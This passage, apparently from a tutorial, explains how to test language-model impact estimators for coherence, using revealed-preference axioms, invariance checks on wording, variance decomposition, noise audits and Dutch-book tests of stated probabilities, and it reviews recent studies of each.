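| Monday | $10 | $5 | 8 filters, 4 nets | $80 |
| Tuesday | $5 | $10 | 4 filters, 8 nets | $80 |

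On Monday, the budget would have covered Tuesday's bundle with $20 left for more filters or nets. If more is better, the estimator's choice that day implies that Monday's bundle is worth more. Its choice on Tuesday implies the opposite.

In economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends transitivity to spending decisions. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the estimator chose it when it could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such choices leads from the first to the second. The estimator violates GARP if it ever chooses the less preferred bundle when the preferred one would have cost strictly less than the budget.

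Afriat's theorem says that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them, meaning that each choice has the highest utility the budget allows. The function can always be one that rises with every good and has diminishing returns. The theorem also gives a way to look for it. The tester needs a utility $u_t$ for each round's choice and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra dollar in that round, such that

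$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\,(\text{cost of choice } s \text{ at round } t\text{'s prices} - \text{budget in round } t)$$

for every pair of rounds. In the example, Tuesday's utility must be lower than Monday's by at least $20\lambda_{\text{Mon}}$, and Monday's lower than Tuesday's by at least $20\lambda_{\text{Tue}}$. No numbers can satisfy both.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends theorems of this kind for testing language models because they make a test complete. If a model's choices satisfy GARP, they are consistent with maximising some utility function, and no further test of the same choices can show otherwise, though that function may be the wrong one.

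Economists often use Afriat's efficiency index to measure how badly choices violate GARP. To compute it, they multiply the budget by a factor $e \le 1$ when deciding which bundles the estimator could have afforded, and take the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1.

However, the index can be 1 even when the choices violate GARP. This would happen if Monday's bundle had cost exactly $100 on Tuesday, because an arbitrarily small cut in the budget would then remove the contradiction. Andrews proves that a tester can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, as long as the estimator spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget.

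In 2023, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks about risk, time, sharing money, and food. According to Andrews, its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The tasks were a fairly easy test because they had only two goods and relatively few budgets. An estimator that always spends half its money on each good would score a perfect 1, even though its choices use no information about either good.

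### Do language models have coherent preferences?

The largest claim for coherence in language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They asked in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome. (With access to the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, a tester can read preferences from those instead. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions for treating them as stable preferences.)

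In random groups of three outcomes, the chance of a cycle fell as models grew and was below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome, so that the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better.

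A ranking doesn't show ratios, so "Utility Engineering" also varied quantities to find how much of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly. A foundation could therefore get different answers from the same model depending on whether it asks for comparisons or a stated policy.

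Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences stay consistent when outcomes get better or worse. They took statements from the earlier study and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one from the same ladder.

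| | Mazeika and colleagues | Ajayi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 500 varied outcomes | 100 ladders with seven versions of an outcome, against 30 fixed statements |
| Tested | 23 models | 16 model configurations, some with reasoning switched on |
| Measure | Share of random groups of three that form a cycle | Share of seven-step curves that never fall |
| Result | Below 1% in the largest models | 59.5% on average, from 10.1% to 80.1% |

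When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They therefore detected the improvements, but often didn't account for them consistently when comparing the steps with other statements.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If steps failed independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 8% of steps fail. Many of those falls may be too small to create a cycle. For example, if a model chooses a ladder statement over a fixed one 16 times in 20 and the improved version 15 times in 20, it still chooses both versions over the fixed statement most of the time.

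Such a fall can occur even under the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Suppose a fixed statement has a mean utility of 0, the original outcome 1 and the improved outcome 1.2, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2 respectively. The improved outcome beats the original more often than not, but because its utility is less certain, it beats the fixed statement only 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the original.

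How often cycles appear also depends on which options are compared. Most random groups of three from 500 varied outcomes contain no close comparisons, so cycles are easy to avoid. Ladders contain many close comparisons, and Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

Their measure can also make a model look better than it is, because a curve passes if the model picks the fixed statement every time, whatever changes on the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, 58%. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, had the lowest pass rate but a significant trend in 87.4% of curves. Some of Opus's lead may therefore come from choices that didn't respond to the improvements. That isn't necessarily a fault, since there may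 be no improvement in someone's finances that outweighs a species going extinct.

Ajayi and colleagues have stronger evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without it (54.1% against 41.3%). Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models tested both ways, by as much as 33 percentage points, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Ajayi and colleagues also report that models did worst on personal freedom and religion, though there were only three ladders for personal freedom and one for religion.

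A tester could apply the ladder design to an impact estimator by describing seven filter programmes that differ only in how long the filters last, and comparing each with 30 other grants. The most useful grants are those the estimator ranks above the programme with the shortest-lived filters and below the one with the longest-lived, because a reversal against one of them could change which programme gets the money.

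## Invariance to wording, order and irrelevant detail

The checks on scale, dominance and ratios change the programme and test how its score moves. An invariance check changes only the description, so the score should not move at all. If the texts $x$ and $x'$ describe the same option, then

$$f(x) = f(x').$$

The rule has no exceptions, but it is difficult to write two descriptions that give the estimator exactly the same information, because each of the usual edits can add or remove some:

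| Edit | Example | How it could carry information | How to verify the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Prevents a quarter of deaths" becomes "prevents one death in four" | A near-synonym can be stronger or weaker | Someone who hasn't seen the scores lists the facts in each version, and the lists must match |
| Order of items | Medical savings come before child deaths | Order can suggest importance, or a sequence in time | Shuffle only items with no natural sequence, and state that the order is random |
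| Units and time base | $7.80 a year becomes $0.65 a month | Rounding changes the figure, and a monthly price can suggest a short programme | Convert the figures back, and state the duration in both versions |
| Gain or loss framing | "600 of 1,000 filters still work" becomes "400 of 1,000 have failed" | "600 work" can mean "at least 600", and the choice of frame hints at what the writer expected | State in both versions that the count is exact and that every filter either works or has failed |
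| Names | District A becomes district F | A real name brings facts about the place or the charity | Use invented names |
| Irrelevant remark | "The charity's logo is blue" | Readers assume that writers mention only what matters | Ask people beforehand whether the remark could change the effect |

Whether two words are equivalent depends on the kind of answer the estimator gives. In their survey of metamorphic testing, Zheng and colleagues replace "good" with "excellent" in a film review, which should not change a label of positive, neutral or negative but could rightly change a numerical rating. An impact score is a number, so scoring a programme higher for "excellent evidence" than for "good evidence" is not an error.

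Whether a charity's name should affect its score depends on what the funder wants. The name of a real charity can identify its track record, which a good estimator should use. But if the funder wants scores based on the application alone, any change in score after a change of name violates invariance.

A single faulty rewording can account for most of the measured effect of wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave language models a multiple-choice exam with several versions of the instructions. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions, and the instructions accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average result. A fifth version left out the request to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded this version. Including it and counting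 the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the instructions' share of the variance to 70%.

### Half a million tests on three models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran 560,000 tests, most of them invariance checks, for *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of the relations. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old models. The tasks were to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate sentiment, and name the relationship between two people or things.

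On average, 18% of the tests failed, with 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2. Four of the relations are the most relevant for impact estimators:

| Edit to the input | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| None (the same input again) | 10% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 11% |
| Sentences shuffled | 14% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |

The models failed one test in nine when irrelevant sentences were added, but they failed almost as often when nothing had changed (first row). The failure rate alone therefore doesn't show that the added sentences had an effect. Small differences between rows mean little because the rows cover different mixes of tasks.

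Cho and colleagues also reran every failed test nine more times. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems fair for the overall failure rate, but more than a third of the tests failed in half the runs or fewer, so a single failure is weak evidence about a particular pair of texts.

In *LLMORPH*, which describes their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report a false-alarm rate of nearly four in ten overall, ranging from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a faulty edit, such as a deliberate misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Another was the software that compared answers, which often marked two answers as different when only their wording differed. Impact estimators return numbers, so testers can avoid the second problem,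 but they still have to decide how large a difference to allow.

Because the tasks came with answer keys, Cho and colleagues could also check how failures relate to errors. They found that the model's answer to the original input was wrong in about a third of the tests that passed and in nearly half of those that failed, though some of these "errors" were acceptable answers that the key didn't list. Errors were only modestly more common in failed tests, partly because a model that gets the original question wrong often makes the same mistake on the reworded one.

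### Splitting the variance of scores

If a score changes after a rewording, the cause may be the wording or ordinary variation between runs. A tester can separate the two by scoring several options in several wordings, several times each. Here are invented scores for three programmes:

| Programme | First wording, two runs | Second wording, two runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 134, 126 | 114, 106 | 120 |
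| Handwashing campaign | 84, 76 | 104, 96 | 90 |
| Bed nets | 164, 156 | 144, 136 | 150 |

The variance of the 12 scores is 716, which divides into three parts:

- Between programmes: the averages of 90, 120 and 150 have a variance of 600, or 84% of the total.
- Between wordings of one programme: each wording's average is 10 points from its programme's average, which gives a variance of 100, or 14%.
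- Between runs of one wording: each score is 4 points from its wording's average, which gives a variance of 16, or 2%.

With so few scores, the split is rough. Averaging two runs doesn't remove all the noise between runs, so some of the spread between wordings is still noise, which a full analysis would subtract.

Averaging more runs removes only the last part. The first wording adds 10 points to the score for the filters every time, so the average of a million runs would be close to 130, not 120. If a tester averages $R$ runs of each of $W$ wordings, the variance of the error that remains is

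$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{WR}.$$

Raising $R$ shrinks only the second term. Taking the variances of 100 and 16 from the example:

| Design | Error variance | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 116 | 10.8 |
| One wording, ten runs | 101.6 | 10.1 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 11.6 | 3.4 |

The last two designs cost the same.

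*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for six models that graded texts using a list of five grades with a description of each. Averaging the grades over ten different orders of the list brought them closer to human ratings. Three different orders were enough for 70% of that gain, while ten runs with the same order gave only 8% of it. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of repetition, because the models ran at temperature zero, where repeated runs hardly differ and averaging them removes little noise.

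In a study of two small OpenAI judges, Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 runs matched the verdict from 50 runs about 95% of the time. But when he rewrote the prompt without intending to change its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those five may have been near-ties. For the rest, more runs would make the two prompts' conflicting verdicts more certain.

Ignoring the variance between wordings also makes results look too precise. Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge's scores of chatbot comparisons under one prompt, then checked whether the intervals contained the average score over three judges and five prompts. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because each interval had narrowed around the score of a single judge and prompt.

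### How large is the effect of wording?

In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%, but the interaction between the two accounted for a further 12.4%. A wording that raised one model's ratings lowered another's. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports the same pattern for prompting strategies, which change a prompt more than paraphrasing does. Strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, and its interaction with the judge explained 5.6%. These effects cancel out across many models, but not for a foundation that uses only one.

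Messing's shares also refer to the average over 141 items. If a wording raises some items' ratings and lowers others, much of its effect cancels out in the average, but the effect remains when a foundation scores a single grant.

Another weakness of shares of variance is that they depend on how different the options are. If the three programmes in the example averaged 117, 120 and 123 instead of 90, 120 and 150, the variance between programmes would be 6. Its share would fall from 84% to 5%, although the estimator would be just as sensitive to wording and just as noisy.

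Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that a reliability coefficient can be a poor guide to accuracy. A Claude model checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. A standard reliability coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for a set of verdicts with no mistakes. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

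Zhu therefore objects to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. A low value may only mean the texts were of similar quality. Testers of an impact estimator can avoid this problem by reporting the spread between wordings in healthy life-years. If rewording typically moves a score by 10, a foundation can rely on the estimator to choose between programmes that score 90 and 150, but not between 117 and 123.

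### Order and labels on the grading scale

Language models used to be extremely sensitive to the format of a prompt. According to Messing, Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that formatting alone could change accuracy by 76 percentage points. Moral judgements varied less in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which reworded dilemmas five ways for two Llama 3 models. On average, two wordings of the same dilemma led to the same choice 81% of the time.

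More recent studies have tested how the grading scale affects scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models grade answers from 1 to 5, then listed the grades in a different order or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. These changes altered 16–28% of GPT-4o's grades, depending on the change and the data set, though the average shift was at most about a third of a point. In the worst case, Roman numerals altered 52% of Qwen3-32B's grades.

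They also count it as a bias that GPT-4o changed about 46% of its grades after seeing a reference answer worth 5. This is less convincing because a reference answer shows the judge what a good response contains, so many of the new grades may be better than the old ones.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) separates the effect of the scale from random variation between runs. It reversed the numbering of the grades, kept each grade's description, and converted the results back to the original scale. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement between the two scales was no higher than agreement between two identical runs, though the size of the drop varied. The equivalent test for an impact estimator is to ask for healthy life-days instead of healthy life-years, in which case a score of 120 should become 43,800.

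Xu and colleagues measured how often each model chose each position in the list of grades. They arranged the lists so that every grade appeared equally often in every position, so an unbiased model would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference, but showing them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

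When a prompt asked for grades on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. In the most extreme case, it moved the average grade by 0.8 points out of 5. A foundation that asks a model to estimate deaths, diarrhoea and medical bills in the same prompt could have the same problem, so it could shuffle the three or ask about them separately.

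These shifts can change decisions. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each question in two ways, using one fixed order of grades and using an average over ten orders. The top answer differed for 15–41% of questions. Some of these differences may only be broken ties, since a single order gives whole-number grades, which tie more easily than the fractions produced by averaging.

### Noise audits

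The same design can compare people instead of wordings. The insurance company whose underwriters differed by about 55% used it in what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call a noise audit. If two premiums average $10,000, a difference of 55% of that average means one underwriter asks for $7,250 and the other for $12,750.

If each person sees each case only once, the auditor can't distinguish disagreement between colleagues from each person's own inconsistency. To separate the two, the auditor has to give people the same case again, preferably after they have forgotten it. This is easier with language models because each run can start in a fresh conversation.

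*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) is close to a noise audit of language models. Seven models scored the same set of calls on several qualities, and on average only 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between the calls. The rest came from some models giving higher scores overall and from differences between models that varied from call to call. By Zhu's argument, the 34.4% would have been higher if the calls had been more varied.

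A model that scores every grant 20% higher than other models do is harmless if the foundation uses it for all applications, because the ranking stays the same. If the foundation splits applications between models, those sent to the higher-scoring model get an unfair advantage. Disagreement about particular grants is more serious because the choice of model then changes the ranking, even when one model scores every application.

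### Stable scores that ignore the content

An estimator that gives every programme the same score passes both invariance and monotonicity checks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a suite of tests for judges, therefore combines edits that should not change a score, such as paraphrases and changes of format, with edits that should. One edit of the second kind rewrites a good answer so that it clearly breaks the grading criteria but keeps its topic and structure.

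*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations with answers from Gemma and Llama models and reversed the grading criterion without changing the answers. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so in only 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the Llama pairs. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may not have been true opposites despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain such low rates. This judge could look robust to paraphrases of the criterion simply because the criterion has little influence on its verdicts.

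Models can also be consistent because they repeat the same mistake. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), Raj and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They found little or no correlation between how consistently a model answered the paraphrases and how accurate it was.

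Later results suggest that the relationship depends on the model's size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases for models with up to 15 billion parameters, and +0.79 for models with 16 to 150 billion. A weak model that always picks the same option is perfectly consistent, which could explain the negative correlation. The positive correlation is encouraging for larger models, but each data point is one model on one data set, so part of the correlation may come from easy data sets, where most answers are both stable and right. It may not hold for questions as hard as how many deaths a grant will prevent.

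## Coherence of probabilities and expected values

Suppose an estimator gives a 60% chance that most of the filters in district A will still work after two years, and a 50% chance that they won't. These are two different events, so no invariance check applies. But exactly one of them must happen, so their true probabilities add up to 100%, and at least one of the estimator's answers is wrong. The error matters because most impact scores are calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by its size and adding the results.

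A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. For two yes/no events A and B, a distribution divides 100% among four outcomes: both happen, only A, only B, or neither. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn ten consequences of coherence into tests. One requires equal probabilities for paraphrases. The other nine, with $p(A)$ for the stated probability of A, are:

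| Rule | Formula | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Nested events | $p(A) \le p(B)$ if A implies B | 0.5 for "at least 90% of filters work", 0.4 for "most filters work" |
| Conjunction | $\max(p(A) + p(B) - 1,\ 0) \le p(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(p(A), p(B))$ | 0.8 and 0.7, but 0.4 for both |
| Disjunction | $\max(p(A), p(B)) \le p(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\ p(A) + p(B))$ | 0.2 and 0.3, but 0.6 for at least one |
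| Sum of "and" and "or" | $p(A) + p(B) = p(A \text{ or } B) + p(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.8 + 0.7 against 0.9 + 0.5 |
| Separate parts | $p(A \text{ or } B) = p(A) + p(B \text{ and not } A)$ | 0.6 against 0.4 + 0.3 |
| Conditional probability | $p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.5 × 0.6 against 0.4 |
| Chain of conditions | $p(A)\,p(B \mid A)\,p(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = p(A, B \text{ and } C)$ | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 against 0.3 |
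| Expected evidence | $p(A) = p(A \mid B)\,p(B) + p(A \mid \text{not } B)\,(1 - p(B))$ | 0.7 against 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 |

The probabilities of two events also set a lower bound on the probability that both happen. If the filters have an 80% chance of lasting and the repair crew has a 70% chance of staying, the chance that the filters fail or the crew leaves is at most 20% + 30% = 50%. The chance that the filters last and the crew stays is therefore at least 50%.

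All these rules are hard constraints as long as the events are related as the tester assumes. For example, "most filters work" and "most filters have failed" are not exact opposites, because exactly half could work. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) avoids such gaps by stating in every question that there are three possible labels and exactly one applies.

This design can also show which kind of question causes the inconsistency. The true probabilities of the three labels add up to 1, so the answers to "is the label X?" should average one third over the three labels, whatever the right label is. Li, He and Li found that Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, averaged 0.380. Its probabilities for single labels were therefore too high on average, though this doesn't show which individual answers were wrong.

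### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose the estimator treats its probabilities as fair prices for bets. It would pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if most filters still work after two years, and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if they don't. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one pays out, so the estimator loses $0.10 whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side. If the probabilities added up to less than 100%, a bettor could guarantee the estimator a loss by buying both tickets from it instead of selling them.

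De Finetti's theorem says that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. One half is easy to prove. Let $b_i$ be the bettor's stake on event $E_i$, and suppose a distribution $\pi$ fits every stated probability $p_i$. The bettor's average profit under $\pi$ is then

$$\sum_i b_i\,(\pi(E_i) - p_i) = 0,$$

and a profit that averages zero can't be positive in every outcome. The other half uses geometry. The coherent sets of probabilities form a convex shape whose corners are the possible outcomes, with 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that doesn't. If the stated probabilities lie outside the shape, a flat surface separates them from it, and the coefficients of that surface are the stakes of a Dutch book.

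Philosophers have used the theorem to argue that rational people must have coherent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out several objections. People can refuse to bet, and reversing every bet would turn the sure loss into a sure gain. Also, someone who can't tell whether a complicated mathematical statement is true may reasonably be 50% confident in it, even though any confidence below 100% in a logical truth allows a Dutch book.

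The first two objections matter little for testing, because the bets are only a way to show that no distribution fits the answers. Incoherence does practical harm by making decisions depend on how someone phrases the question. Suppose an estimator gives the filters a 60% chance of lasting when asked whether they will last, but a 50% chance of failing when asked whether they will fail. A foundation that funds the filters only when their chance of lasting exceeds 55% will fund them after asking the first question but not after asking the second, which implies a 50% chance of lasting. The last objection does affect testers, because incoherent answers may be reasonable when a check relies on a fact the estimator doesn't know, such as that the district's only clinic is in a particular village. The tester should state such facts in the questions.

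### Finding the best Dutch book

With many answers, a tester needs a systematic way to find Dutch books and to measure how bad they are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. They ask language models for the probability that a stock's return on a future day will fall in a given range. The method has four steps:

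1. List the events and the stated probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$.
2. Divide the possibilities into the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Andrews and Sarkar divide a day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Combining these ranges gives 14 events, leaving out the impossible and the certain one.
3. Set $M_{ij} = 1$ if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 otherwise. A stake of $b_i$ on event $i$ then earns $b_i(M_{ij} - p_i)$ in outcome $j$. Negative stakes are bets against the event.
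4. Find the stakes that give the highest profit in the worst outcome:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \ \min_j \ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Total stakes must be limited because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit. The result is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. This brings in

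$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} \approx 0.0111.$$

If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one ticket and pays the same amount on another. If it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about $0.011 per dollar staked in every case.

The same number measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising each of the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the largest by 0.0111 gives about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which fit together. No coherent set of answers can be reached with smaller changes to all three. In general,

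$$\text{guaranteed profit} = \min_\pi \ \max_i \ |\pi(E_i) - p_i|,$$

where the minimum is over all probability distributions. To see why the profit can't exceed this distance, take any distribution $\pi$. The guaranteed profit is at most the average profit under $\pi$, which is at most the largest gap $|\pi(E_i) - p_i|$ multiplied by the total stake of 1. A minimax theorem shows that the best Dutch book reaches the limit.

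Treating the profit as a distance also gives an upper limit on the incoherence that rounding can cause. If an estimator rounds coherent probabilities to whole percentages, no answer moves by more than 0.005, so the profit can't exceed 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which reduces the limit to 0.00005.

The profit depends on both the size of the contradiction and the number of bets needed to exploit it. A gap of 0.0334 between a probability and the sum of two others gives a profit of 0.0111, but the same gap in a negation pair gives 0.0167 because exploiting it takes only two bets.

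### The arbitrage and frequentist metrics

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor's profit by letting prices move. In their arbitrage metric, the stated probabilities are the opening prices of a market maker, who adjusts a price as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $q$ earns $\log(q/p)$ if the event happens and $\log((1-q)/(1-p))$ if it doesn't. The metric is the largest total profit that the bettor can guarantee. For an event with stated probability $a$ and its negation with stated probability $b$, it is

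$$V(a, b) = -2 \log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

For 0.5 and 0.6, this gives

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{0.20} + \sqrt{0.30}\right) \approx -2 \log 0.9949 \approx 0.01.$$

The bettor earns this profit by moving the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way. For each of the ten rules, Paleka and colleagues count a metric of 0.01 or more as a violation.

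A bet on a conditional question is void if the condition doesn't come true. If the bet still counted, someone who gave a probability for "the crew repairs the pumps if a flood damages them" would win or lose money in years without a flood.

Their frequentist metric compares the contradiction with sampling error. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the world $n$ times and reports the share of simulations in which an event happens. Even if the simulation is perfect, a reported probability has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so an event and its negation, estimated in separate simulations, may not add up to exactly 1. The metric for negation is

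$$v(a, b) = \frac{|a + b - 1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a) + b(1-b) + 0.001}},$$

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues allow for the error of 400 simulations and use a 99% confidence level, so a violation is any value above $2.58/\sqrt{400} = 0.129$.

The three measures treat the same contradictions differently:

| Probabilities of an event and its negation | Profit in the linear program | Arbitrage metric (violation from 0.01) | Frequentist metric (violation above 0.129) |
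|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

In each of the last two rows, the sum of the answers differs from 1 by 0.1, so the linear program gives both rows the same profit. The last row scores much worse on the other two metrics because a probability of 0.89 leaves an 11% chance for the negation, eleven times the 1% that the forecaster stated.

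The linear program suits impact scores, because an error of 0.05 in the probability of an effect worth 30 healthy life-years shifts the total by 1.5, whether the probability was near 5% or near 50%. The logarithmic metric is better when the ratio between small probabilities matters, such as when a funder compares the chances of two rare disasters.

The choice of 400 simulations only sets how strict the check is and doesn't reflect how much a particular forecaster's answers vary. Li, He and Li measure that variation by asking every question twice. If the sum of the two probabilities in a negation pair changes by $d$ between repeats, noise alone would typically produce a violation of about $d/\sqrt{2}$, because the difference between two runs has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of one. Averaging this estimate over many pairs gives a noise floor. Jev's average violation was about five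 times that floor.

### Selected rules or all implications

A set of answers can pass every test of a pair of events and still be incoherent. Suppose an estimator gives each of three villages a 50% chance of a cholera outbreak, and gives each pair of villages a 0% chance of both having one. Each pair passes the conjunction test, since two events with a 50% chance can exclude each other. But if no two villages can both have an outbreak, the three probabilities can sum to at most 100%, and here they sum to 150%. The linear program uses all six answers at once and finds a guaranteed profit of one twelfth.

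Testing only selected rules can also make an uninformative estimator look good. An estimator that answers 50% to every question passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules, including negation and expected evidence. It fails the conditional rule (because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5), the chain of conditions, and the rule on separate parts.

By contrast, the linear program tests everything that coherence requires of the answers it receives, just as Afriat's theorem covers everything that utility maximisation requires of a set of budget choices. Passing it is still no stronger evidence of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Adding questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a tester should compare two estimators only on the same set of events.

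The drawback is the amount of computation. Forty separate yes/no events can distinguish about a trillion outcomes, and the program needs a constraint for each. Andrews and Sarkar limit the number to 256 by using at most four days with four ranges each. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a compromise in which a bettor may combine at most $k$ statements. Raising $k$ never lowers the guaranteed profit, and a bettor with no limit finds every contradiction. For a fixed $k$, the computation grows manageably with the number of statements. The full check is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

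For an impact estimator, a tester could group the questions by subject and run the linear program on each group. One group might cover the share of filters still working after two years, divided into four ranges. Checking selected rules is more practical for questions that link the groups. The program also shows which answers contradict each other, because the best Dutch book places bets only on those. In the stock example, it included bets on only three of the answers.

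### Coherent impact scores

A probability is the expected value of something that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule on expected evidence therefore also holds for other expected values, including impact scores. If exactly one of the cases $C_1, \dots, C_m$ will come about, the score should be the average of the scores in those cases, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V = \sum_k p(C_k)\,V(\text{given } C_k)$$

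Suppose there may be a cholera outbreak in the region around district A, which 1,000 filters in one district couldn't prevent. An estimator gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of a regional outbreak | 0.2 |
| Score of the filters if it comes | 300 |
| Score of the filters if it doesn't | 50 |
| Score of the filters overall | 120 |

The first three answers imply an overall score of

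$$0.2 \times 300 + 0.8 \times 50 = 60 + 40 = 100,$$

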